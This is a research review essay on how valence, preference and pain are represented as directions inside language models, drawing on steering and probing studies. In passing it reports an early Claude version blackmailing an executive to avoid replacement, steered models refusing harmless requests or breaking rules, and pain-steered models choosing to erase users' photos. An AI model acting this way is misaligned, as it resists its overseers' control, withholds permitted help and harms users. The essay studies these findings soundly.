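In the earlier report, steering moved choices by only about 17 percentage points, even on pairs where the model had no firm preference. The choice of layer probably explains most of the difference. The earlier probe came from layer 31, but Gilg and colleagues found that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26 and has almost no effect beyond layer 35. The layers where preferences are easiest to read therefore come after the layers where steering changes them most.

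The 1% and 99% figures are not fully independent. The intervention steers the story and the scam in opposite directions at the same time, so the two extremes mirror each other. To find out whether raising a task works as well as lowering one, researchers have to steer one task and leave the other alone.

When Gilg and colleagues did this, the overall swing was about half as large. If either task was harmful, pushing a task up or down shifted the choice by similar amounts. If both were benign, pushing one down made Gemma choose the other, but pushing one up left the choice close to 50:50. They attribute this to saturation, meaning that the Assistant already values most ordinary tasks so highly that there is little room to raise their value further.

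Thurstone's formula can't produce this asymmetry by itself, because raising a task's utility by 1 helps it exactly as much as lowering it by 1 hurts. The ceiling has to be in how the model values tasks. If values can't go above 5 and two benign tasks are both at 5, raising one by 3 leaves it at 5 and the choice stays at 50/50, but lowering it by 3 takes it to 2, and it loses.

The direction might instead mainly carry a warning, strong for harmful tasks and absent for benign ones, which would also explain these results. Steering a task down would add a warning and steering it up would remove one, but a benign task has no warning to remove, so steering it up would do nothing. We would expect this one-sided effect if models have separate systems for good and bad and the researchers have mostly found the one for bad.

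Testing harmless tasks that the Assistant dislikes could distinguish between these explanations. If there is a ceiling on a single axis, a tedious formatting job has plenty of room to rise, so positive steering should make the Assistant choose it more often. If the direction carries a warning about harm, steering should have little effect because the job has no such warning to remove. The result would also help interpret the same direction's effect on refusals and ethical warnings.

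### The failure on Qwen

Qwen's preferences are easier to predict than Gemma's, but Gilg and colleagues could not steer them. Steering at six layers produced swings between −0.05 and +0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma. Adding a vector up to twice the typical length of the activations at one layer didn't help.

Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's design may be responsible. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many specialized sub-networks. Other researchers have found such models harder to steer with one direction.

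The Qwen experiment was also small, with only ten pairs of tasks. Steering worked in Gemma between about 27% and 42% of the way through the network, but in Qwen the researchers tried layers at 25% and 50%, and then only later ones. If the two models are organized alike, the experiment skipped most of the region where steering should work. It is therefore weak evidence that Qwen's choices don't depend on the direction, but the causal evidence that a model's choices do depend on it still comes only from Gemma.

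### Sufficient but not necessary

Gilg and colleagues claim that a preference vector exists, but they don't claim it is the only one. To look for others, they removed the direction from Gemma's activations, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this. The new probes predicted preferences on familiar topics almost as well as the first, but performance on unseen topics dropped sharply after the first removal. The later probes had apparently learned facts about particular topics, such as which kinds of mathematics problem Gemma likes, while the original direction represents what preferences on different topics have in common.

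The direction also depends to some extent on the tasks used to find it. The researchers left out each of the five collections in turn, refitted everything, and compared the new direction with the original. The cosine between them was lowest, at 0.705, without the everyday instructions, and highest, at 0.959, without the main collection of harmful requests, which makes up about a tenth of the tasks. The other collections also contain some dubious requests, but the preference vector clearly does more than separate harmful tasks from the rest.

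A bigger problem for the idea of one axis is that removing the direction while Gemma chooses barely changes its choices. Gilg and colleagues removed it at every token, in one or more layers, including the layer where steering works best, and Gemma made the same choice as before on 98–99% of pairs. By contrast, Radwan found that removing one valence direction reduced a Qwen model's judgments of film reviews to chance.

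Steering a model along a direction can determine its choices even if the model doesn't need that direction to choose. Similarly, a forged letter of recommendation may determine which of two applicants gets a job, but an employer who ignored all letters might hire nearly the same people, because interviews and exam results usually favor the same applicants. Gemma may have many signals of how attractive a task is, most of which agree. Steering makes one signal strong enough to outweigh the others, while removing that signal leaves the others in place.

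The control result is puzzling, though, because removing a random direction changed more choices than removing the preference vector did, with agreement between 75% and about 96%. Gilg and colleagues suggest that removing a random direction can disrupt computation the model is using. The size of the disturbance may also matter, since removal deletes more when the activations extend further along a direction, and they did not match the directions for this. They also accept that one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a part of the model to matter, and that removing several at once would be a better test.

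Another experiment gives a rough idea of where in the model the choice forms. The researchers ran a pair of tasks through Gemma in one order, copied the activations at the end-of-turn token, and pasted them into a run with the tasks in the opposite order. Pasting at a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24 or from layer 35 onward, but between layers 28 and 34 it reversed more than half of the choices.

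Some of what they copied was only the position of the chosen task. In a follow-up, pasting reversed about 84% of choices when both runs had the same tasks. It still reversed about 31% when the second run had two unrelated tasks, as if the model had carried over an instruction to take whichever task came second. By this stage, the token seems to hold a decision, either alongside a value for each task or instead of one. A decision between two tasks is a single quantity even if it was based on separate tallies of good and bad, so researchers should look for those tallies earlier, at the tokens of the tasks themselves.

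### What "one axis" can mean for preferences

Only one direction predicts preferences on unfamiliar topics. This is the strongest evidence for a single axis, but a model with two systems could easily produce the same result. Suppose such a model chooses by the difference between positivity and negativity, like the imaginary model with good and bad at right angles. A probe fitted to its utilities will find the direction for that difference, and removing this direction leaves only the sum. If positivity and negativity vary equally from task to task, the sum is uncorrelated with the difference, for the same reason that the PANAS scales looked independent. A new linear probe can't predict the utilities from the sum, so the first direction would generalize and the later ones would fail, as in Gemma.

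"One axis" is a fair description of Gemma's preferences in the sense that one number per task summarizes the choices reasonably well, one direction predicts this number across topics, and pushing along that direction is enough to change what the model does. For Qwen, the evidence supports only prediction. The removal experiment is evidence against the claim that the choice passes through a single direction, even in Gemma. Choices between single tasks can't test whether the axis is a scale with good on one side of neutral and bad on the other, because they don't show where neutral is.

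Gilg and colleagues' tasks might provide a test for a second quantity. Some of the prompts that set values against each other should be both appealing and objectionable, and some of those will have about the same utility as a bland everyday instruction. The preference vector should score the two kinds of task similarly. If a classifier could still distinguish them using the rest of the activations, on topics it wasn't fitted to and after controlling for how dramatic the prompts are, that would be evidence that the model represents a conflict that its choices don't reveal.

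## Do good and bad states point in opposite directions inside models?

Choices between tasks can't show where a model's attraction ends and its aversion begins. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing clearly good and bad states, such as winning and losing a game, with a neutral state. If good and bad share one axis, they should lie in nearly opposite directions from neutral.

### Rulers, card indexes and receipts

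In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) built a maze out of emoji that have little emotional meaning. At each turn, a language model moved in one of four directions. In one version, a ruler emoji brought a reward, a card index brought a punishment and a receipt brought neither. The models learned the maze through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely and punished ones less likely.

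The researchers then computed one vector from moves that led to rewards and another from moves that led to punishments. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, the conference version of the paper, describes the two as pointing in nearly opposite directions.

Both vectors had effects far outside the maze. The punishment vector promoted words about failure and impossibility and aligned with directions for negative emotions. Steering with it made models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse more requests and keep going back over their reasoning. The reward vector did the opposite.

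Swapping the rewarded and punished emoji gave the same results, so the models' associations with rulers or card indexes don't explain them. The effects also appeared in several model families and mostly persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers.

Vectors taken from a trained model also steered models that had never been trained on the maze. Vectors computed from an untrained model's own moves had little emotional structure, which suggests that untrained models didn't already have preferences about rulers. So the direction existed before the maze training, and the training connected the maze to it.

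### Where the vectors start

The word "antiparallel" needs care because Han and colleagues measured the reward vector from the pooled average of punishing and neutral moves, and the punishment vector from the pooled average of rewarding and neutral moves. Each baseline lies partway towards the opposite pole, which makes the two vectors point in more opposite directions.

Some algebra shows by how much. Take the neutral average as the origin, and let **g** and **b** be the averages for rewarding and punishing moves. Suppose **g** and **b** have equal length and a cosine of *c*, and the groups in each pool count equally. Then

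reward vector = **g** − **b**/2

punishment vector = **b** − **g**/2

cosine between them = (1.25*c* − 1) / (1.25 − *c*)

| Cosine measured from neutral | Cosine measured from the pools |
|---|---|
| −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −0.93 |
| 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 |

This method would give a cosine of −0.8 even for a model with fully separate systems for good and bad, at right angles to each other, so nearly antiparallel pooled vectors are only weak evidence for one axis.

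Han and colleagues also measured both vectors using only the neutral moves, and the vectors still pointed in opposite directions. Two fully separate systems would have given a cosine near 0. The maze result is therefore the strongest evidence so far that good and bad share an axis in language models.

The average for neutral moves lies between the averages for rewarding and punishing moves, but the three form a triangle, not a straight line. Rewarding and punishing moves therefore share something that neutral moves lack, perhaps only that something important is about to happen. The cosine can still be near −1 if the triangle is flat. If neutral is off the line by a fifth of the distance from the line's midpoint to either end, the cosine is −0.92. If it is off by half of the midpoint-to-end distance, the cosine is only −0.6.

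The maze also has no tile that is both good and bad, and adding one might not help. Reinforcement learning usually combines rewards and punishments into one number, so a tile with a reward of 1 and a punishment of 1 would count as 0, the same as a receipt. A better test would use ordinary text in which a model succeeds at one goal while failing at another, such as fixing a bug but deleting the user's files. Researchers could then compare the activations with those for an uneventful task. If they differed in some direction other than the welfare axis, and not just because the text was more dramatic, the model would be representing a conflict that the axis can't show.

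### Doing well and feeling well

Han and colleagues call the direction a "functional welfare" axis, meaning an estimate of how well things are going for a system relative to its goals. They don't claim that the system experiences anything. The direction also tracks whether models answer mathematics and general-knowledge questions correctly, even among answers given with similar confidence, so it isn't only a measure of confidence.

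Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, think this definition is too far from the ordinary meaning of welfare, because it implies that any model failing at its task has low welfare, even if nothing it does resembles distress. They would count only behavior that both depends on the model's own estimate of how well it is doing and resembles signs of high or low welfare in beings with moral status. A LessWrong post, *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms*, argues that the axis combines a model's ability to detect failure with its overreactions to failure, such as refusing harmless requests. Pushing a failing model up the axis might therefore make it less able to detect that it is failing.

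This matters for the dispute about one axis or two because something may be both good and bad, like a comic sketch that is funny but cruel, while the answer to a sum can't be both right and wrong. A direction that mainly represents success and failure at a single goal should therefore be bipolar, even in a model that weighs a task's attractions and drawbacks separately.

The results with supervised fine-tuning fit this interpretation. A model that learns by copying good moves is never punished, yet much the same axis appears. The axis may therefore separate moves the model would make from moves it treats as mistakes.

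It is also unclear how strongly the axis links a model's behaviors in ordinary use. Steering along any direction changes everything that depends on it at once, so sentiment, confidence and refusals would shift together even if they seldom do so otherwise. Jhaveri and colleagues review the evidence and find that welfare-like states are weaker and less consistent without steering. Their own experiments with Gemma 3 27B give some evidence that such states occur naturally. Simply rejecting the model's answers raised several indicators of frustration and made it more likely to break rules, though the researchers call these results preliminary.

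### The "value axis" in Qwen3-8B

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a similar direction without training a model in a maze. They used 300 transcripts of a guessing game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 as feedback. In the next paragraph after the player works out the rule, the researchers compared the activations before and after the point where the player satisfies it. For example, in "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", they would subtract the average activation over the tokens before the dash from the average over the tokens after it.

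The direction they found in Qwen3-8B tracks whether the model expects to succeed. On competition mathematics problems, the score along this direction was higher when the model said its answer was correct, and it dropped just before the model changed course with a word like "Wait". Steering upwards made the model change course less often, and steering downwards made it change course more often. When the researchers asked whether answers were *incorrect*, the effects reversed, so the direction doesn't just track saying yes.

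Jiang and colleagues describe their value axis as related to the functional welfare axis. Both concern progress towards a goal, and steering along them has similar effects on confidence and backtracking. The two might be the same direction, but similar effects don't establish that. The welfare axis also has demonstrated links to emotion words and refusals, and it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones held with the same confidence, whereas the evidence for the value axis is mostly about confidence.

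The evidence is clearer that the value axis differs from a preference vector. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen to pick a particular word from a list. After training, that word had the highest value of the options in 36% of trials, up from 21%, but only when it was in the model's own answer. Its value didn't rise in the same way in the user's list, and raising an option's value there didn't make the model choose it more often.

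In Gemma, by contrast, steering the tokens of two tasks along the preference vector almost completely determined which task the model chose. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Gilg and colleagues couldn't steer choices in a much larger Qwen model either. Still, Jiang and colleagues give the simplest explanation, which is that the value axis reflects how confident the model is in what it is doing rather than how desirable an option is.

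Real requests from users show the same pattern. The highest-scoring ones asked the model to extract specific facts from a text and return them in a fixed format. The lowest-scoring ones included questions about whether Taiwan is part of China and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. The synopsis request is harmless, but it is harder to know when a synopsis is right than when extracted facts are.

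This method could not have found two axes, because it subtracts the state before success from the state after it. That always gives a single direction, with no separate direction for failure and no neutral point. The tokens after success also come later in the paragraph, so part of the direction may encode position. Position wouldn't explain why correct computer code scores higher than scrambled code along this direction, but it could inflate how well the direction separates "before" from "after" in new games.

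### Good, true or just "yes"?

Other researchers use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The method seems neutral between one axis and two because nobody has to label the good examples in advance.

PCA is less neutral than it seems, because it can produce a strong first component that distinguishes good from bad even when a model has a separate direction for each. In the earlier imaginary model, neutral text was at (0, 0), good news at (2, 1) and bad news at (−1, 2). With equal numbers of each, the first component runs from bad to good, along (3, −1), and accounts for 75% of the variation. The second runs from neutral to emotional, along (1, 3), and accounts for the rest.

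Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." To find the axis, they applied PCA to activations from 134 of the statements. At layer 28, the first component explained 26.3% of the variance, and its scores correlated with the model's stance at 0.892. No other component's correlation with stance exceeded 0.3 in absolute value.

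Steering along this component also affected other judgments. Increasing it made the model rate news headlines as more positive and shifted its choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana".

Lu and colleagues then found separate directions for two other tasks, in which the model judged whether words were positive or negative and whether statements like "'a' comes before 'b'" were right or wrong. They report that scores on the original axis correlated with scores on the word-valence direction at 0.964 and with scores on the truth direction at 0.995. They conclude from this that the model represents what is good and what is true along one "valence-assent axis".

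Those correlations make the directions look more similar than they are, because they compare scores. If every true statement were at (1, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would give identical scores despite being at right angles. When Lu and colleagues compared the directions themselves, the correlations were 0.556 for valence and 0.640 for truth, which correspond to angles of roughly 56 and 50 degrees. The directions overlap far more than they would by chance, but they are clearly not the same.

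The part they share may represent agreement more than valence. Lu and colleagues recorded activations at the last token before the model's answer, when it had probably decided what to say. In all these tasks, one answer is affirmative in some sense ("support", "positive" or "right"), so the shared part could be a decision to endorse something. It can't just be the word "yes", because the answers in the original task were the letters A and B, which stood for support and oppose.

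Models sometimes get the alphabet questions wrong, so these questions help distinguish whether the axis tracks truth or the model's own answer. In seven of the eight models tested, the scores predicted the model's answer better than they predicted the truth. Gemma-2-9B was right only 51% of the time. Its scores perfectly separated the statements it accepted from those it rejected, but a random true statement outscored a random false one only about 71% of the time. The axis clearly tracks what the model will assert, but it is less clear that it tracks truth.

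Valence probably still has some role, since choosing between words didn't require the model to agree with anything. But pairs like "correct" and "incorrect" are close in meaning to "yes" and "no". A cleaner test would reverse the question, as Jiang and colleagues did, and ask whether each headline is *sad*. Happy headlines would still score high if the axis tracks valence, but sad ones would score high if it tracks assent.

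Lu and colleagues' method revealed a second dimension to some extent, since their second component seems to track how strong a judgment is. But PCA would find direction and strength whether the model represented reasons for and against separately or had one axis plus intensity. If it represents them separately, statements with strong reasons on both sides should score higher for strength than statements with weak reasons on both sides.

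### 171 emotions in Claude

Work on emotion words doesn't ask models to judge anything, so a direction for agreement can't explain its results. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding". They then fed the stories back through the model and used the model's activations to derive a vector for each emotion.

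When the researchers applied PCA to these vectors, the first component correlated with human ratings of the words' valence at 0.81, and the second with ratings of their arousal at 0.66. So the main difference among Claude's emotion vectors is roughly the difference between pleasant and unpleasant, as in Russell's circle.

The vectors are also connected to preferences. The researchers offered Claude pairs of activities from a list of 64, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping defraud elderly people of their savings. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, how strongly an activity activated the emotion vectors predicted how much Claude preferred it, and positive emotions went with stronger preference. Steering with a positive emotion while the model read an option also increased its preference for that option.

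This is good evidence that something like valence contributes to Claude's choices. But we can't infer much from it about the number of axes, since happiness would make an option more attractive whether or not it was the opposite of sadness. With a separate vector for each emotion, researchers could run the double-injection test described earlier, using "happy" and "afraid".

Bad emotions don't all have the same effects, either. In a test where an early version of the model could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive, it did so 22% of the time. Steering with "desperate" raised this rate, but so did reducing "nervous". Both emotions are unpleasant, so if only their valence mattered, adding one and removing the other should have had opposite effects. Even if Claude has a single valence axis, it must also represent different kinds of bad states.

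### An axis that changes with depth

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and found the same structure as in Claude. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the researchers ran both models on both sets of stories. At the best layer, the first component's correlation with human valence ratings reached 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma.

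But those layers were at different depths. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero for the first half of the network, then rose sharply and passed 0.60 at layer 21 of 32. In Gemma, it peaked at layer 13 or 16 of 42, depending on which stories were used. With the Apertus stories, it then fell to almost zero by layer 18.

Gemma still seems to represent which emotions are pleasant in the layers where the correlation fell sharply, since the overall arrangement of the emotions stayed similar from layer to layer. PCA orders directions by how much the data vary along them, so another difference between emotions can replace valence as the first component while the model still represents valence.

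The direction of valence also changed with depth. When van der Ben and colleagues compared the valence directions from different layers of Apertus, using its own stories, no cosine exceeded 0.49 in absolute value. Nearby layers of Gemma agreed somewhat better. Some of this variation is probably noise, since there were only nine stories per emotion. But if the change is real, a single axis can describe one layer but not the whole model, and a direction found at one layer may not work for steering at another.

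The choice of stories affected the second component even more. Its correlation with arousal was 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma on the Gemma stories, but only 0.17 and 0.21 on the Apertus stories. A researcher using only the Apertus stories might have concluded that valence was the only psychological dimension worth reporting.

Different models represent what is good in somewhat similar ways. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the first component of nine emotions in 14 language models. The resulting valence axes correlated at 0.995 on average between Qwen3 models of different sizes, but at 0.585 between model families. Because the method keeps only the first component, it can show that models order emotions similarly, but not whether a second dimension would separate good from bad.

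### The two arms of the V

Emotions form a V rather than a straight line in these models, with neutral near the point. Choi and Weber found this shape in two smaller models, and it also appeared in the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

The V may be a single bent line, even though it takes two dimensions to draw. To check, Choi and Weber used Isomap, a method that measures the distance between two points by stepping through their neighbors. The route from joy to sadness goes down one arm and up the other, which straightens the V. In one dimension, Isomap preserved the emotions' nearest neighbors noticeably better than straight-line distances did, but with two or more dimensions it made almost no difference.

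The bent line describes only some of the differences among emotions, because valence is important but far from the only way they differ. In Gemma-2-9B, differences among 20 emotions were spread over about 17 dimensions, and the first dimension clearly dominated in only 16 of the model's 42 layers.

Arousal could produce the V-shaped bend, but so could two separate systems if each text activated only one of them. If the systems are separate, texts that are both good and bad should fall between the arms of the V. If good and bad instead cancel along one bent line, those texts should fall near the point of the V.

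The map couldn't show this, because Choi and Weber built it only from Reddit comments that had a single emotion label several raters agreed on and that the model had classified correctly. These filters are a reasonable way to get clean examples of each emotion, but they exclude the comments most likely to combine good and bad feelings. Adding those comments to the map, with a control for arousal, would be a simple test of whether the space between the arms is really empty.

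## Are good and bad states processed as mirror images?

If good and bad are two ends of one axis, we would expect a language model to treat them roughly as mirror images. The same layers would handle both, and pushing the model towards one would have about the opposite effect of pushing it towards the other. The nearly opposite directions for reward and punishment in the maze are consistent with this, but other experiments have found differences between the two sides. These differences don't necessarily rule out a single axis, because moving the same distance along an axis can have a larger effect on one side of neutral than on the other.

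An early sign of asymmetry came from text-only experiments. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would give up points in a game when the prompt stated that an option came with pain or pleasure. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 prioritized avoiding pain over points even when the pain was mild, but tended to prioritize points over pleasure even when the pleasure was intense. A single axis that is steeper on the bad side could produce this pattern. The models could also have picked it up from training text, in which avoiding pain is sensible and abandoning a goal for pleasure often isn't.

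### Accepted and rejected

In *Negative Before Positive*, Sohan Venkatesh used activation patching to find where three small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, process good and bad news. Venkatesh copied activations, one layer at a time, from a sentence such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" into a neutral sentence about an email from the program. The score measures how far the model's reply leans towards words like "congratulations" and away from a "negative" list.

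Across 100 sets of sentences, the effect of bad news peaked earlier in the network than the effect of good news in all three models. Bad news peaked between 14% and 27% of the way through, and good news between 53% and 66%. The difference was clear for academic and personal news but weaker for career news, where it was borderline in two of the models.

The early peak for bad news may only reflect distinctive words like "rejected", as Venkatesh also suggests. Some of the sentences could help test this, such as "My biopsy results came back positive and I need further treatment", which gives bad news using a word usually associated with good news. If bad news still peaked early in a set of sentences like this one, distinctive words would be a poorer explanation.

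Another problem is that most words on the "negative" list are neutral ones such as "okay". Venkatesh tried two other lists, with properly negative words such as "unfortunately" and "failed", and good news still raised the average score while bad news lowered it. But that check covers the size of the effect on the model's replies, not the layer where it peaks.

The paper defines a peak as the layer with the "maximum" change in the score but doesn't specify whether the sign counts. This hardly matters for good news, but bad news lowers the score, so a signed maximum would select the layer where it lowered the score least. Copying a word that both sentences share has no effect in the first layer, because the model hasn't yet combined words with their context. The peaks for bad news could therefore cluster near the bottom of the network. This problem doesn't arise if Venkatesh used the absolute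 size of the change.

The steering results don't support a clean split between good and bad either. Adding the good-news direction to neutral sentences, such as one about borrowing a library book, shifted 92–100% of them towards positive words. Subtracting it shifted 70–84% towards the "negative" list. If good and bad lie on one axis, moving away from good should produce signs of bad, but a shift towards this list may only mean that the model became less enthusiastic. The bad-news direction had weak effects in the two Qwen models, and in the Llama model it had the opposite of the intended effect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the early layers hold a usable signal for bad.

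### Zones with a hidden history

Berg and Kaiser avoided emotional words. They told a model that it was in "Zone K7" or "Zone M2", labels with no obvious meaning, and had it write a few sentences about its experience there. It visited each zone six times. During visits to one zone, they steered the model along their valence direction, towards good or bad. Then they switched the steering off and asked which zone the model would continue in.

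Steering changes what the model writes, so the model may leave a zone because it has just described it as terrifying. To rule this out, the researchers also ran a version in which the model wrote all its descriptions without steering. They then fed the finished text back through the model and steered it only while it processed the passages about one zone. The text was the same with and without steering, and the only difference was in the KV cache, the stored results of earlier computation that the model uses to produce each new token.

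The hidden steering still influenced how strongly the model favored a zone. In one session with OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, positive steering multiplied the odds of choosing the steered zone by about 5.8, although the model would have chosen that zone without it. Across 160 sessions with this model, the more positive the steering, the more the model favored the steered zone. Steering in random directions at the same strength had much smaller effects, centered near zero.

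The effect was robust in five of the seven models. Gemma-3-27B was one of the exceptions, although Gilg and colleagues could control its choices between tasks almost completely. Part of the reason may be that Berg and Kaiser steered every model at its middle layer (layer 31 in Gemma), while Gilg and colleagues found that steering worked mainly in earlier layers. Gemma also tended to avoid a zone whenever the steering was strong, whether it was positive or negative.

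In the models where the effect was robust, good and bad therefore look roughly like opposites when the outcome is a choice between zones. But when the researchers asked which zone the model would *avoid*, the effect not only reversed, as it should, but also became much larger in OLMo-2-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. In Qwen3-32B, the effect of valence stood out from that of random directions only because of the answers about avoiding. Continuing in one of two zones means avoiding the other, so a model that just read off a value for each zone should answer both questions equally well. The models seem to use that value to different degrees for the two questions, or to use partly different information.

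The link between valence and choice develops during training. Berg and Kaiser ran the same transcripts through four published versions of OLMo from different stages of training. Hidden steering had almost no effect on the choices of the version that had only learned to predict text. The effect was still small after the model learned to imitate example answers. Most of it appeared with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which developers show the model two answers and make the preferred one more likely.

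The valence direction barely changed, with cosines above 0.995 between all four versions. DPO therefore seems to have connected an existing direction to the model's choices, much as training in the maze did. DPO also only compares better answers with worse ones, so it provides little training signal about where neutral lies.

The induced state doesn't seem to be specific to the model. When the passages described visits by someone called Maya, steering on those passages moved the model's own choice about as much as steering on its own visits did, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested. The steering also affected the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. It apparently made the zone a good or bad place for anyone. The method can still be used to study how a model represents value, but it is a less exact parallel to an animal avoiding a place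 where it was hurt.

### Removing a bad state and seeking a good one

In their last experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B control over its own steering. They first applied an unexplained "adjustment" for two turns, then gave the model one tool that applied the adjustment to its next reply and another that cleared it. The steering was off in the first round with the tools. From the second round onwards, they applied it by default and recorded how often the model cleared it.

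| Steering in force | Rounds in which the model removed it |
|---|---|
| Negative, full strength | about 35% |
| Negative, half strength | about 21% |
| Positive | 4–5% |
| Random direction | about 7% |

The model sometimes removed the negative steering while denying that it had any experiences. In one transcript, it wrote that it couldn't say how things were going for it and, in the same reply, called the tool that cleared the steering.

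The model did much less to get into a good state. In the first round, with the steering off, it applied the positive adjustment in 27 of 200 conversations (13.5%). This was more than the 6.5% for random directions, but not significantly more than the 10% (20 of 200) for a model that had never been steered. The model also didn't always stay in the good state. In the example that Berg and Kaiser print, it applied the positive adjustment at half strength and cleared it one turn later.

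The two halves of this experiment measure different things, so the apparent asymmetry between bad and good may reflect that difference. The model removed the negative state while that state was active and could directly affect its behavior, but it had to seek the positive state from neutral, based on two earlier turns. Similarly, a person may take an aspirin for a headache and still not plan ahead for pleasure, whether or not pleasure and pain share a scale. A fairer comparison would test both from neutral, by letting the model either arrange a positive state for the next turn or prevent a negative one. The zone experiment comes closer, since the steering was off when the model chose, and its choices there followed both positive and negative steering.

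OLMo's unsteered descriptions of the zones were already mildly positive on average, which may also explain why positive steering had less effect than negative steering. If the model starts near the good end of a single axis, positive steering has much less room to move it. Gilg and colleagues suggest a similar ceiling to explain why pushing up one of two harmless tasks had little effect.

There are simpler explanations too. Negative steering makes a model write as if something is wrong, and "reset" is what people do to a machine when something is wrong. Unlike the zone experiment, this experiment didn't separate the effect of the words from that of the hidden state, and it used only one model.

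### A direction for pain

The valence direction in these experiments combines distress, frustration, weariness and dread into one bad pole. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) tried to isolate one kind of bad state, pain. They wrote 100 sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain (sustained confusion or repeated failure). Another 100 described fear, anger or disgust, bad events, harmless bodily sensations, or nothing emotional. In each of 25 open models from five families, they subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's and removed patterns that were prominent in the second group.

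The resulting direction separates pain sentences from controls well. With naturally worded sentences, a random pain sentence had a 93% to 100% chance of scoring above a random control, depending on the model. The range was almost the same for sentences not used to calculate the direction. Sentences about painless injuries scored lower than pain sentences in every model, but higher than the other controls, so the direction responds partly to injury itself.

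How distinct pain is from other bad states depends on the baseline. The published pain direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. But its controls include sentences about fear and negative emotion, so subtracting them removes much of what pain shares with those states. Using neutral sentences as the baseline instead raises the cosines to 0.58 and 0.77. Pain is then about as close to negative emotion as fear is, since fear and negative emotion have a cosine of 0.66. Part of the pain direction is still specific to pain, but the larger part is shared with other bad states.

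Tagliabue and colleagues argue that pain has no clear opposite, since a person who isn't in pain may be cheerful, calm or worried. When they steered models backwards along the pain direction, the models sometimes described themselves as calm and relaxed, and sometimes as concerned or alarmed. If pain and pleasure were two ends of a single axis, we would expect something more like delight. The choice of controls probably explains much of this mixture. Moving away from pain means moving towards the average of the controls, which include frightening situations as well as soothing ones, such as sunlight on the skin or the weight of a blanket. Repeating the experiment with only neutral sentences as controls would better test what lies opposite pain.

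### Harm to the model and harm to the user

The researchers next measured the pain direction in 420 short conversations. In some, a user insulted, threatened or repeatedly rejected the model, and in others the user was suffering. The scores below are in standard deviations from each model's average, so a negative score means only that a category is below that average.

| Direction | Harm aimed at the model | Suffering user |
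|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 |

In all 25 models, harm to the model scored higher on the pain direction than the user's suffering did. A user's kidney stone or broken arm scored lowest, at −1.43, below casual chat. Gaslighting scored highest, at +0.85.

The conversations also differ in content, because users insulting a chatbot talk about different things from grieving users. The researchers partly addressed this by rewriting 60 of the hostile conversations so that users aimed the same words at themselves, for example changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". In the rewritten conversations, the pain direction rose only about half as far above its level in neutral conversations. So the target of the insult matters, but the wording seems to account for much of the remaining rise. The scores were also taken just before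 the model replied, so the direction may track the pain of whoever speaks next rather than the model's own.

These results are evidence against the simplest single-axis account, in which every bad situation gets a single badness score, because a grieving user raises activation along the negative-emotion direction and lowers it along the pain direction. But a model could represent many kinds of bad and still combine them with good on one scale when it chooses, just as a firm combines several kinds of expense with its revenue to calculate profit. Finding several kinds of bad also doesn't show that good is a separate system.

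### Pain without relief-seeking

An animal in pain usually tries to make it stop. Tagliabue and colleagues tested whether the pain direction has this effect by giving three steered Qwen2.5 models a choice of two buttons. They had first trained the models not to respond with a denial to every question about their states, so the button-choice rates may differ from those of the public versions.

Pain steering made the 32-billion-parameter model less likely to choose a button that "relieves your pain" and has no drawbacks. When the alternative was a switch connected to nothing, the model chose relief 86% of the time without steering, 81% under random steering, and 56% under pain steering. The pain-steered model chose to end the conversation in only 4% of trials.

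Instead, steering made the model choose harmful buttons that offered it nothing:

| Harmful button and its alternative | Pain | Sadness | Fear | Random | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the user's photos, or do nothing | 75% | 59% | 3% | 13% | 0% |
| Erase the user's photos, or switch on a lamp | 83% | 10% | 7% | 8% | 0% |
| Erase the model's own weights, or switch on a lamp | 88% | 36% | 15% | 15% | 1% |

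Pain steering seems to disrupt how the model weighs consequences, at least at the strength used, rather than give it a preference for harm. When asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts. Its factual knowledge was unaffected, with 138 of 200 answers correct under pain steering and 137 without it. At half the original steering strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times that strength, they depended on which button came first.

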